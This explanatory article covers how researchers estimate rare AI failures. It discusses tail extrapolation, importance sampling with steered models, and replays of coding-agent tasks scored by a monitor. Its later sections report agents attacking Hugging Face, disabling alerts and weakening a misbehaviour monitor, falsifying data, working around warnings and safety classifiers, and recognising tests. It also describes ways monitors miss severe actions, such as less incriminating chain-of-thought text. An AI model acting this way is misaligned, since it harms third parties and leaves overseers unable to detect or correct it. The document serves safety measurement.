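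With 44 test prompts and 891 later ones, the average forecast equals the highest score expected from 2.7 times as many prompts. The same formula gives a factor of nearly five for a hundredfold extrapolation. In the numerical example, this would mean forecasting 6% when the highest elicitation probability is typically 2.5%.

The *curvature term* appears when the tail curves. The forecast is too high if very high scores become rare faster than a straight line implies, and too low if they become rare more slowly. Jones and colleagues argue that the line should be straight whenever the maximum tends towards a Gumbel distribution. Schwarzer and Niekum give the normal distribution as a counterexample. Its maximum tends towards a Gumbel distribution, but its tail curves, so extending a straight line from any part of it gives a forecast that is too high.

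The *occupancy term* lowers the forecast when the test misses a rare kind of failure that occurs in deployment. In the earlier example, one prompt in 10,000 was dangerous. A test of 1,000 prompts would have a 90% chance of including none of these, while 100,000 later prompts would contain about ten. The ten highest test scores would then all come from ordinary prompts, and a line through them would not reflect the dangerous ones. The method is most vulnerable to kinds of prompt that are too rare to show up reliably in the test but common enough to show up in deployment, which here means between about one in 1,000 and one in 100,000.

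Schwarzer and Niekum call the usual overestimate safety-favourable, because a developer who acts on it will be too careful. But developers can't depend on it, since the forecasts were too low for all eleven models they tested on real WildChat prompts marked as toxic. A developer can remove the average bias of the rank term by extending the line less far. In the case with 891 later prompts, the developer would read off the score that 2.1 prompts in 891 would exceed, instead of one in 891. This correction doesn't account for kinds of failure missing from the small test, and it removes the overestimate that might have partly offset them.

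### Training a model to be predictable

Schwarzer and Niekum then try to change the model so that the forecast fits it better. They repeatedly divide a pool of prompts at random into a small mock test and a larger mock deployment, make the forecast from the test, and compare it with the actual scores. Their *forecastability loss* is

L = Σ wⱼ (Qⱼ − Yⱼ)²

where Yⱼ is the j-th highest score in the mock deployment, Qⱼ is the forecast for it, and the weights wⱼ give equal importance to each order of magnitude of deployment size. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce L. The random division changes at every step because, with a fixed one, the model learned to raise the scores of the particular prompts in the test.

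On its own, this loss often made models more predictable by making them more dangerous. When a forecast is too high, raising the actual risk brings it closer to the forecast. The researchers therefore blocked any part of an update that would increase a prompt's risk, and added a penalty for losing the model's original abilities.

They tested the method in a password game with Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. The system prompt contained a secret word and an instruction never to reveal it. Most user prompts were moderately effective attempts to extract the word, but about 0.3% contained text that an optimisation program had designed to make the model reveal it. A test of 44 prompts would contain none of these about 87% of the time, while the 891 deployment prompts would almost always include at least one.

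Training reduced the squared error of the forecast for the worst prompt by a factor of about 60 on passwords not used in training. It also reduced the highest probability of a leak by about 40 orders of magnitude, as did ordinary fine-tuning against leaks. In the first version of the paper, ordinary fine-tuning improved the forecast by a factor of about 16, but according to a later version, this figure came from using the wrong formula.

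The second experiment used a program that moves through an 8 × 8 grid towards a goal while avoiding traps. Most layouts had no traps, and about 1.5 in 1,000 had many. The risk score was *regret*, the amount by which the program's expected reward fell short of the best possible. Training reduced the worst regret on new layouts to less than a third of its original value and the squared forecast error by a factor of 14. Ordinary training to reduce regret lowered the squared forecast error by about as much, a factor of 15. With a simple correction fitted to past forecasts, the factors were 52 for the first method and 26 for ordinary training.

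Both experiments are small, and the large gains do not show that the tails became straighter. Lowering all the risks also brings the scores closer together, which by itself reduces the error. Schwarzer and Niekum adjusted for this effect in a later password test and a test on toxic WildChat prompts, and the adjusted error was about five times as large as before training. Their main method had made the models safer, but not easier to forecast by this measure.

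A gentler version of the training, which limits both changes in risk and the squeezing of scores, reduced the squared error by a factor of 4.4 for passwords and 3.2 for WildChat, roughly halving the typical error. This gain is modest but more convincing, and most of it remained after the adjustment. Some individual prompts became riskier, although the highest risks fell on average.

The password experiment also does not show that the training helps with kinds of attack that nobody has thought of, which is the hardest problem. The researchers tested the model on new passwords, but the same kinds of attack had appeared in training. A developer who already has examples of a rare kind of attack can use them to improve the model or add them to the test.

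### When later prompts differ from the test

Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution and differ only in number. This was true in their experiments because they drew both sets from the same pool. They suggest that developers could approximate this match with past conversations or a small beta test, but note that a beta test does not account for changes over time. Those changes could make the fitted line's slope or height wrong.

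Deliberate attackers cause a more serious problem. The simulated attackers in the experiments did not learn from earlier attempts, but a real one can refine prompts that nearly worked. Even repeating the same prompt raises the chance of success. If the worst of 100,000 prompts has an elicitation probability of 1.7%, the chance of at least one success is about 16% in ten attempts and 81% in a hundred. The forecast of aggregate risk assumes only one reply per prompt drawn from the pool, so it would be far too low if users shared the most promising wording.

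The team says adversaries may adapt and people may use models in new settings as capabilities change, but it leaves the effect of these changes on its forecasts to later research. It also considers using an optimisation program to search directly for harmful prompts. This can uncover failures that random prompts miss, but the program may search among the wrong kinds of prompts or find ones that no user would write.

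Real deployments may also be far larger than those in the experiments. The largest deployment in the experiments was at most a thousand times the size of the test, while a popular model may answer billions of prompts. Jones and colleagues seem optimistic in thinking that going this far requires "only slightly more extrapolation" on their logarithmic plot. For a millionfold extrapolation from ten scores, Schwarzer and Niekum's formula implies an average overestimate equivalent to about 90 times as many prompts, even if the tail is perfectly straight. A deployment that large also has many more chances to include a rare kind of prompt that was missing from the test.

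Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to measure elicitation probabilities after release and updating the fitted line as new prompts arrive. This would shorten the extrapolation and show the developer some changes in how the model is used. It would work best for risks that build up gradually, because if a new attack succeeds on its first attempt, there are no rising scores to extrapolate from.

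## Estimating outputs too rare to appear in ordinary sampling

Anthropic's method needs an elicitation probability for every test prompt, and small probabilities take many samples to measure. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that estimating a probability of one in a billion with a relative standard error of 10% takes about 10^11 samples. With *importance sampling*, the analyst gets more of these rare outputs from a small number of samples by sampling from an altered model that misbehaves often, then correcting for the alteration. In tests published in 2026, it matched plain sampling of harmful replies with a tenth to a twentieth of the samples. For some much rarer but harmless outputs, it was over 800 times as efficient.

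### Sampling from an altered model

Statisticians call the original model the target and the altered one the proposal. If the target produces reply x with probability p(x) and the proposal produces it with probability q(x), each harmful reply drawn from the proposal counts as p(x)/q(x) of an event, a ratio called the reply's weight. The estimate is the sum of these weights divided by the total number of draws, N.

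Suppose a model can give a harmful answer in only two ways, A and B, with a total probability of 10 in 100,000. The table compares two proposals.

| Reply | Target | Good proposal | Weight | Poor proposal | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 in 100,000 | 30% | 0.0002 | 50% | 0.00012 |
| B | 4 in 100,000 | 20% | 0.0002 | 1 in a million | 40 |

With the good proposal, the average contribution of a draw is 0.3 × 0.0002 + 0.2 × 0.0002 = 0.0001, which is the correct probability. The estimate is unbiased for any proposal that can produce every harmful reply, because q(x) cancels out of q(x) × p(x)/q(x). A thousand draws contain about 500 harmful replies and give a relative standard error of 3.2%. Plain sampling would need ten million replies for the same precision.

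The poor proposal is also unbiased, meaning that its estimates average to the true rate over all repetitions, but it is useless in practice. It produces A even more often, but B is 40 times rarer than in the target. In 999 out of 1,000 repetitions, a sample of 1,000 draws contains no B, and the estimate is about 6 in 100,000, which is 40% too low. In the remaining repetition, a single B adds 40/1,000 to the estimate, making it 400 times too high.

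Yang and colleagues split the error into two parts:

(relative standard error)² = [(1 − r)/r + D/r] / N

Here r is the probability that the proposal gives a harmful reply, and D measures how unevenly it amplifies the different harmful replies. D is zero for the good proposal and about 80,000 for the poor one. With 1,000 draws, the poor proposal's relative standard error is about 1,265%, four times that of plain sampling. The analyst would usually not notice, because in a sample without B every harmful reply is A and has the same weight, so the estimate appears accurate to within about 3%.

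The analyst can calculate the weight of any reply from a language model, because both models assign a probability to each successive token (a word or part of a word). The weight is the product of the tokens' probability ratios, so small differences accumulate. If the proposal makes each token of a 200-token reply 5% less likely, the reply's weight is about 28,500.

### Harmful replies from five open models

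Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied importance sampling to replies that a safety-trained model almost never gives. They gave five open models 313 harmful requests from a public benchmark, without any jailbreak. A grader, which they call a judge, scored each reply from 0 to 1, and they counted scores of at least 0.75 as harmful. For each request, they first compared the reply each model produces by always choosing the most likely next token with 10,000 randomly sampled replies.

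| Model | Requests with a harmful predictable reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of the increase may come from grader errors. If the grader wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, it would have a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 10,000 harmless replies. The error rate seems to be lower for Olmo's replies, since 82% of requests produced no flags. If the false-positive rate is the same for every request, it can't be much above 2 per 100,000 for Olmo. It may be higher for the other models.

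Angell and colleagues create a proposal distribution by steering the target model, shifting its internal activations as it writes so that it refuses less often. Steering needs no further training, and they can adjust its strength. Strong steering produces harmful replies more often, but these may be quite different from those the unsteered target would write, so the importance weights become more uneven.

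To keep the proposal close to the target, the researchers blend the two models' probabilities for each token and sample from the target alone after the first few tokens. If the target's share of the blend is s, no token's ratio can exceed 1/s, and every ratio after the switch is 1. With equal shares and a switch after ten tokens, for example, no weight could exceed 2^10, or 1,024.

The ideal proposal would produce only harmful replies, in the same proportions as the target. Angell and colleagues can't sample from it, so they used a tenth of the requests to estimate which combination of settings comes closest, then applied those settings to all 313. For every model, the chosen proposal had a smaller error than versions with other steering strengths.

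### How far the check reaches

The researchers drew 1,000 replies to each request from the proposal, and most of the weighted estimates agreed well with those from 10,000 ordinary replies. The researchers report that 500 draws from the proposal are enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000, while 500 ordinary replies would have only a 5% chance of containing a harmful reply.

The claimed saving of 10 to 20 times partly reflects the size of the test. A comparison of 500 or 1,000 draws with 10,000 replies can hardly demonstrate a larger saving, even if there is one. The reference estimates are also noisy. At a probability of 1 in 10,000, the 10,000 replies would contain only one event on average, so agreement with the reference shows only that the estimate has roughly the right order of magnitude.

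The comparison also leaves out every request with no harmful reply among the 10,000. For Olmo, this leaves about 56 of the 313 requests. The exclusion introduces the same selection bias as in accident blackspots. A request with a true probability of 1 in 100,000 has about a 10% chance of producing a harmful reply in the reference sample. The comparison includes the request only if it does, and the reference estimate is then at least ten times too high.

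Estimates far below 1 in 10,000 are therefore unchecked, including the estimate of 5 × 10^(−12) for Phi-4 on one request. That estimate may be correct, but the poor proposal in the example shows that an estimate can also be low because the sample missed the harmful replies the target is most likely to write.

The evidence that the estimates can rank prompts is better. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways without trying to make them more effective. Some rewordings changed the estimated risk by several orders of magnitude. For the request just mentioned, the highest estimate was 1.5 in 1,000. For 100 requests, the researchers then sampled 100 ordinary replies to the original and to the version with the highest estimate. The share of requests that produced at least one harmful reply rose from 11% to 61% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4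 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen. Chance errors in the estimates could not have caused this rise, because the replies were new.

Two further tests covered sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination, with 20 innocuous but leading questions for each. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size. It helped more with sycophancy, which was rarer.

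### Earlier work on small transformers

Wu and Hilton (2024), at the Alignment Research Center, began the comparison of methods for such rare outputs with *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. Their models always chose the most likely next token, so the randomness came from the input rather than from sampling. The inputs were, for instance, random strings of unrelated English words or fragments of Python code. They estimated how often such inputs would lead the model to choose a particular token.

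The models had one, two or four layers. For each model and each of eight kinds of input, Wu and Hilton ran 2^32 inputs (about 4.3 billion) to find the true probabilities and selected 256 tokens with probabilities between 10^(−9) and 10^(−5). Each method could then use up to 2^16 (65,536) model calls.

Two of the methods used importance sampling to search for inputs that produced the token. The other two used *activation extrapolation*, which fits a probability distribution to the model's internal activations or output scores and calculates the chance of the rare output from that distribution. It requires no examples of the output. The better of these two methods splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent. Combining every first part with every second part turns 65,536 real activations into 4.3 billion synthetic ones.

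Importance sampling was more accurate than activation extrapolation, and both did better than plain sampling. Wu and Hilton still consider extrapolation useful because importance sampling fails if the search finds no examples. Their example is a hypothetical model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input that produces a given hash is practically impossible, but the hash's probability is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

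### Scoring estimates that may be zero

Comparing such methods requires a suitable measure of error. Squared error is a poor choice, because mistaking 10^(−6) for 10^(−9) adds almost nothing to it. For a true probability μ and an estimate m, Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss:

μ/m − ln(μ/m) − 1

Wu and Hilton scored estimates with the Itakura–Saito loss, which depends only on the ratio of the true probability to the estimate. The loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low, 1.4 for one ten times too high, and infinite for an estimate of zero. They avoided infinite losses by adjusting each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would know in practice.

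Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a loss that is finite at zero:

∫ (t − μ)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = μ to t = m

Weighting the loss by μ^(α−2) makes the penalty for a given relative error about the same for common and rare events. The small constant ε limits the penalty for zero, and α determines whether underestimates or overestimates are penalized more. The two penalties are about equal at α = 1.5. Setting α = 2 and ε = 0 gives the Itakura–Saito loss. Setting α = 1 and removing the weighting gives the excess loss used to judge the GPT-5.4 forecasts, which penalizes an overestimate by a factor of ten almost five times as much as an underestimate by the same factor. A developer worried about missing a danger would want underestimates penalized more.

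A smaller ε increases the penalty for an estimate of zero. With the value used for α = 1.5, the penalty for estimating zero when an event has probability 10^(−7) is over 100 times the penalty for a tenfold error. Parulekar and Liu report that the ranking of methods stayed the same when they varied ε over four orders of magnitude.

### Reaching a rare event in stages

Parulekar and Liu also tested *multilevel splitting*, which divides a rare event into a series of fairly common steps. They applied it to activations in Wu and Hilton's small transformers, scoring each activation by how close the model is to choosing the target token.

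1. The method starts with 2,000 activations and keeps the 40% with the highest scores.
2. It copies the survivors until there are 2,000 again.
3. It moves each copy at random in many small steps, rejecting any step that takes the score below the current threshold.
4. It raises the threshold and repeats the process until the model would choose the target token.

The estimate is the product of the shares that survived each stage. If 40% survive each stage, reaching an event of probability 10^(−9) takes about 23 stages, since 0.4^23 is roughly 10^(−9).

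The most accurate method depended on the loss. With α = 1.5, multilevel splitting was the most accurate for the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with activation extrapolation for the two-layer model. With α = 2, extrapolation did better because it tends to overestimate, and that loss penalises overestimates less. The importance sampling methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens. Parulekar and Liu also corrected an error in the public code for extrapolation, which improved on its 2024 results.

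Multilevel splitting depends on a fitted distribution of activations, and its random steps can reach activations that no text would produce. Errors for individual tokens varied widely. The reference probabilities are also uncertain for the rarest tokens, because an event of probability 10^(−9) occurs about four times in 2^32 inputs, giving a relative standard error of 48%.

### Training the proposal

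Yang and colleagues return to random replies to a fixed prompt, as in the work of Angell and colleagues, but they train the proposal instead of steering it. In each round, the current proposal writes a batch of texts, and a training step changes its weights to make the event more likely. A penalty for departing from the target keeps the proposal from concentrating on a few easy ways of producing the event. The method strengthens the penalty when the importance weights w become too uneven, as measured by

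(Σw)² / (n Σw²)

for n draws. This ratio is 1 when all weights are equal, but it cannot reveal kinds of output that are missing from the sample. In the two-reply example, it would be 1 for the harmful draws in nearly every sample from the poor proposal.

The method needs a signal that indicates how to make the event more likely, but it doesn't need examples of the event. For the main test, in which a particular token had to appear somewhere in the text, Yang and colleagues used the average log-probability of that token. For an agent that gains extra permissions and then deletes data, they suggest a signal based on the delete command alone. Such a signal would also steer sampling towards harmless failed attempts, which waste samples. A signal that missed some ways of deleting data would be worse, because samples in which the agent used those ways could have enormous weights.

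The tests covered more than 300 events in GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2, models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. Using single tokens as the events made accurate reference values possible. At each step of an ordinary text, the model assigns a probability to the token coming next. Adding up these probabilities until the token appears gives an unbiased estimate of the event's probability, and the token need not appear at all. For the rarest events, the reference values had relative standard errors of about 1%.

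For token events with probabilities between 10^(−7) and 10^(−9), the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even with training included. With GPT-2 and 128 draws per estimate, 95% of the estimates for a typical event with probability below 10^(−7) were within a factor of about 16 of the true value. This is enough to distinguish a probability of one in a hundred million from one in a hundred thousand, but it is far less precise than the 10% precision that would require 10^11 ordinary samples. The reference values used to check the estimates are much stronger than those of Angell and colleagues, but the events are much simpler than a harmful reply.

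### From one prompt to a deployment

A deployment's overall rate also depends on how common each prompt is, which importance sampling over replies does not measure. If a prompt makes up somewhere between one in a million and one in 10,000 requests, its contribution to the rate is uncertain by a factor of 100 even if its risk is known exactly. The rewordings add to this uncertainty, because a developer would need to know how often people use each version of a request. Better estimates for individual prompts could serve as inputs to Anthropic's extrapolation across prompts, but they can't account for a dangerous kind of prompt that is missing from the test.

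Angell and colleagues suggest estimating risks for prompts that imitate ordinary use. A developer with stored conversations could instead use prefixes from those conversations. The developer would also have access to the model's internals, which steering requires and which outside testers of commercial models usually lack.

Weighting does not remove the grader's errors. On average, false positives add as much to the weighted estimate as they would to one from ordinary sampling, so a grader that wrongly flags 2 in 100,000 harmless replies makes an estimate of 5 × 10^(−12) meaningless. In any one set of draws, a false positive can distort the weighted estimate more. For example, a refusal that the target writes 90% of the time and the proposal writes 1% of the time has a weight of 90. If the grader wrongly flags one such refusal among 1,000 draws, the estimated risk rises by 9 percentage points.

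Long outputs are also difficult, because every token contributes another ratio to the weight. Angell and colleagues tested single replies from models without extended reasoning, and the longest texts in the token tests had 50 tokens. They give a formula for conversations with several turns, which also needs a simulated user, but have not tested it. A coding agent may write many thousands of tokens in one task, and nobody has yet shown that the weights stay manageable at that length.

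## Coding agents: severe events that a simulation did not contain

OpenAI estimates rates for coding agents by counting events in replayed tasks. It gives a new model tasks that its employees gave to Codex, its coding agent, and an automated monitor grades what the model does. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, never triggered the monitor's highest severity level in a replay of 54,218 tasks. Even with a perfect monitor, this result is consistent with up to 55 such events per million tasks. Two months before the release, hundreds of OpenAI's agents had attacked another company during hacking exercises, a kind of work the replay did not include.

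### Simulated tools

An agent reads files, runs commands and sends network requests, sometimes hundreds of times in one task. Williams and colleagues point out that a developer replaying a task can rarely rebuild every outside system as it stood originally, but that letting an untested model act on live systems could cause the harm the developer wants to forecast. They instead have a second language model simulate the tools' responses.

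This tool simulator has access to the original conversation, so a repeated command gets the same result as before. It can also run commands in a copy of the code from the time of the task, search a database of past tool calls and their responses, and read from network services without changing them. To test the simulator, the team showed GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated version of the same turn and asked which was real. Without these four aids, GPT-5.4 picked the simulated turn as the real one 11.6% of the time. With them, it did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected if it could not tell the two apart.

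The team used about 120,000 past Codex tasks. When GPT-5.4 repeated its own tasks in the simulator, the monitor flagged its work about as often as in real traffic. This is encouraging after the large environment errors in the chat forecasts, but because GPT-5.4 was already in use, the result doesn't show whether forecasts for a new model would be accurate.

The simulator is also likely to be least realistic when an agent does something severe. Williams and colleagues note that the original conversation helps the simulator less when the new model acts differently from the earlier one. If an agent tries to break into a server that the earlier model left alone, the simulator has no record of how that server responds.

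A coding replay, like a chat replay, covers only one turn, so it can't show a plan that develops over several turns or that several agents work out together.

### Severity levels and flags

The monitor grades each turn from 0 to 4. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), severity 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. Examples are deleting cloud data without approval, disabling a monitoring system and uploading passwords to an unapproved service. Severity 4 is for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan, so an agent that destroys data out of haste would get a 3, however great the damage.

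OpenAI published the first of these simulations in the GPT-5.5 system card in April 2026. The card reports a severity-3 rate of 0.01% for both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, and no severity-4 flags. GPT-5.5 had slightly more flags than GPT-5.4 in several categories, nearly all of low severity. For instance, it was more likely to treat existing work as its own or to start changing code when the user had only asked a question.

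A rate that rounds to 0.01% can be between 5 and 15 per 100,000, so one model's rate could be up to three times the other's. If the simulation was as large as that of Williams and colleagues, 0.01% corresponds to about 12 flags per model, which gives a 95% interval from about half the observed rate to nearly double it. These figures support OpenAI's conclusion that GPT-5.5 had a low propensity for severe misalignment in internal use, but they can't establish that it was as safe as GPT-5.4.

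For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI replayed the same 54,218 tasks with the new model and with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Tasks flagged | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Severity 1 or 2 | 19.46% | 13.62% |
| Severity 3 | 73 (0.135%) | 34 (0.063%) |
| Severity 4 | 0 | 0 |

Sol's severity-3 rate is more than ten times the 0.01% that OpenAI had published for GPT-5.5, and Astra's is about six times that figure. The agents had not necessarily become worse, because OpenAI increased the categories it tracked from 6 to 11 between the two cards, and the tasks were different. A developer who used the GPT-5.5 figure as a baseline for Astra would have found a sharp deterioration, although the comparison on shared tasks shows an improvement.

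### What the zeros allow

By the rule of three, no severity-4 flags in 54,218 tasks give a 95% upper bound of 3/54,218, or 5.5 per 100,000. At that rate, a million similar tasks could contain about 55 severity-4 events. The true number may well be zero, but the simulation results are consistent with either number.

The severity 3 rate is easier to estimate. Astra's 34 flags imply about 630 in a million tasks, with a 95% interval of roughly 430 to 880.

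Both results apply only to work like that in the sample. OpenAI chose tasks that included at least one tool call and whose conversation and files it could still recover. Tasks that depended heavily on outside systems may be harder to recover, and an agent could do the most harm beyond its own workspace in those tasks. OpenAI also warns that its employees' tasks differ from its customers', and treats the results more as a signal about internal risk than as a measure of external safety.

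### Could 34 against 73 be chance?

Astra's rate of severity-3 flags is 53% lower than Sol's, with a 95% interval of about 29% to 70%. If the two models had the same rate, the chance of the 107 flags splitting at least as unevenly as 34 to 73 would be about 0.0002.

Both models received the same tasks, so a change in users or projects cannot explain the difference. The shared tasks also allow a more sensitive test, which counts only tasks on which the monitor flagged exactly one model, because a task with both models flagged does not show which is worse. If the monitor flagged both models on x tasks, the test compares 34 − x with 73 − x. The gap is still 39, but fewer flags contribute noise, so overlap can only strengthen the result. With no overlap, the probability is the 0.0002 above. If both models were flagged on 17 tasks, the split would be 17 to 56, and the probability would fall to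 about 0.000005.

The evidence for a difference would be weaker if flags came in groups. Several tasks may come from the same employee or the same faulty set-up, and one model may misbehave in all of them. The difference would no longer be significant at the 5% level if the variance inflation factor reached about 3.7, which would happen if flags typically came in groups of four. That is possible, but such groups would have to be common.

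The monitor almost certainly flags Astra less often, but this may not mean that Astra misbehaves less often. The monitor reads each agent's chain of thought, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is less likely than Sol to write incriminating information there. This would explain the whole gap only if the monitor caught Astra's severe actions less than half as often as Sol's, which seems unlikely because the monitor can also see what an agent does. A smaller difference in detection is plausible. If the monitor caught Astra's severe actions 80% as often as Sol's, the real reduction would be 42% instead of 53%.

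Astra also recognised tests more often. Its reasoning showed signs of this in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer severity-3 flags. This is reassuring only to the extent that Astra's suspicions appear in its written reasoning. In the test of realism, GPT-5.6 Sol mistook Astra's simulated turn for the real one 42.6% of the time, so the simulation was good but still somewhat recognisable.

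### How much the monitor misses

The best evidence on the monitor comes from the GPT-5.5 card. OpenAI took 21 real internal transcripts that people had labelled as severity 3 and ran the monitor on each ten times. It graded them at severity 3 or above in 205 of 210 attempts (97.6%).

The 210 attempts are closer to 21 independent tests than to 210, because ten readings of one transcript mostly repeat the same judgement. If the monitor had read each transcript once and missed one, the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for its recall (the share of severe transcripts it catches) would run from 76% to almost 100%. If it had missed none, the interval would start at 84%. A recall of 76% would raise the estimate of Astra's severe cases from 34 to about 45, which is still within the sampling noise of the count.

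How OpenAI found the 21 transcripts could matter more than their number. Its reviewers mainly read transcripts that the monitor has already graded 3 or 4. If the 21 came from those transcripts, an earlier version of the monitor had already flagged them, and recall measured on them would be too high.

The monitor did less well on 63 transcripts that people had labelled as borderline severity 3, grading 69% of them at 3 or above and 98.2% at 2 or above. The severity-3 count therefore depends on how the monitor grades borderline cases. Astra had about 7,400 tasks with flags at severity 1 or 2. If 1% of them belonged at severity 3, they would add 74 cases to the 34 already counted.

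OpenAI also tested how the monitor would handle misbehaviour that nobody had described to it. For each severe example, the team removed the relevant category, or nearly all detail about it, from the monitor's instructions and ran the monitor again. The monitor still graded 95% of the examples at severity 2 or above, but fewer than half at severity 3. It would therefore probably flag a new kind of severe behaviour, but the flag would be among thousands of minor ones that people rarely read. OpenAI said in April that it was developing further stages to pick out unusual cases at severity 1 and 2.

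The same weakness affects the bound on severity 4. If the monitor recognised only half of severity-4 events, the upper limit would double from 55 to 110 per million tasks. Nobody has measured the monitor's recall on real cases, because only false positives and synthetic tests have ever triggered this level. The monitor caught 100% and 99.1% of sabotage attempts in two synthetic sets, but these contained only attempts that researchers had thought of in advance.

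### Seven hundred agents, one incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on hacking exercises broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack.

The 1,200 agents were not independent. OpenAI explains in its account of the incident that it meant to keep most agents in training and evaluation isolated from one another, but a message board emerged. Treating the agents as independent trials would give a very precise result, 58% with a standard error of 1.4 percentage points. But one attack involving 700 agents has a variance inflation factor of 700, so it counts as a single event when estimating how often such attacks happen.

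Grouping on this scale would also make a clean record nearly useless. Suppose that deployed agents worked in groups of 1,200 that attacked together or not at all. Then 54,218 tasks would amount to about 45 independent groups, and seeing no attacks in them would be compatible with an attack in one group out of 15. If 700 agents joined each attack, the upper bound would rise from 5.5 to about 3,900 events per 100,000 tasks. A larger replay of the same kind would not help, because its agents would not interact.

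The effect is milder when events occur in smaller groups. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reportedly counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 agent runs, all in 10 of the runs. If the actions were spread as evenly as possible, they provide about as much information as 10 independent events. If one run contained ten of them, they provide about as much as 3. The relative standard error is then between 32% and 55%, compared with 23% for 19 independent events.

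### Incident lists without denominators

In September, OpenAI began publishing incidents under a new disclosure framework, starting with six (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). By mid-October the list had grown to 19, according to Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI*. Most of the incidents had happened in May or June, and OpenAI identified or published them only months later.

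Calculating a rate from the 19 incidents requires knowing how many tasks the agents did. OpenAI also discovers some incidents months after they happen, so a low count for September may only mean that it has not yet found that month's incidents. Of the four June cases that the company published in October, it had discovered three in August or September. Slow reporting causes the same problem in vaccine monitoring.

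The hacking exercises and training runs differed from the employee tasks in the simulation, so what happened in them does not refute the simulated rates. The simulation estimated how often an agent misbehaves when an OpenAI employee asks it to do ordinary engineering work. It did not cover agents that work for hours on nearly impossible hacking problems and can reach one another.

Some incidents occurred in ordinary work. *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* (Ghaffary, 2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had weakened an internal monitoring system during two internal coding tasks. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation yet. OpenAI gives disabling a monitoring system as an example of severity 3, and at Astra's simulated rate a million tasks would produce hundreds of severity-3 flags. Two such tasks are therefore unsurprising, although the simulation did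 not indicate which safeguards the agents would disable.

OpenAI wrote in September that no real case had ever reached severity 4, the highest level, although hundreds of agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. Either the monitor did not cover those agents, or it failed to detect what they were doing, or such an attack does not count as part of a broader misaligned plan. In each case, the lack of severity 4 cases is weaker evidence of safety than it would otherwise be.

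After incidents of this kind, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 attributes the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models behave in cybersecurity evaluations.

### Rates from other settings

The Astra card contains several other measurements with denominators or percentages for both models. Most come from tests that OpenAI built to provoke misbehaviour. Where the card gives a reasoning setting, these figures are for the highest one. In the last row, Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, asked the models to do simulated research on AI welfare and checked whether they falsified the data.

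| Setting | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Sol's rate as a multiple of Astra's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed coding tasks, severity 3 | 0.135% | 0.063% | 2.1 |
| Office tasks, with instructions on when to ask the user | 8.0% | 3.0% | 2.7 |
| Office tasks, without those instructions | 18.8% | 3.4% | 5.5 |
| Working around a warning | 64% | 19% | 3.4 |
| Attacking a decoy during very hard hacking tasks | 55.4% | 0% | – |
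| Falsifying data in simulated research | 36% | 0.17% | 212 |

Astra does better in every row, which makes a real improvement more credible. However, the improvement ranges from a factor of 2 to a factor of 212, so a developer can't measure it in one setting and apply it to another. The factor of 212 is also rough, because Apollo ran Sol only 100 times, compared with 10,000 runs for Astra. Apollo does not regard Astra's low rate as substantial evidence, because the model often said it was being tested and there was little time for the evaluation.

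Small changes in the instructions can affect the rate of harmful behaviour as much as the choice of model. AISI placed Astra in simulated hacking challenges where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When AISI stated more explicitly that the internet was off limits, the same model did so in 2 of 500 runs. This 30-fold drop is far larger than the difference between Sol and Astra on coding tasks. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and AISI does not yet know how much this influenced its actions.

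In its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that during actual internal use the model occasionally tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, and more rarely tried to access a service illegitimately. Together, these attempts occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, about as often as with the earlier Mythos 5.

This figure isn't directly comparable with Astra's 0.063%, because the two have different denominators and the two companies count different behaviours. A completion is a single output of the model, and an agent may produce many in one task. If a task took 100 completions and each incident affected only one of them, a rate of 0.01% of completions would mean incidents in about 1% of tasks.

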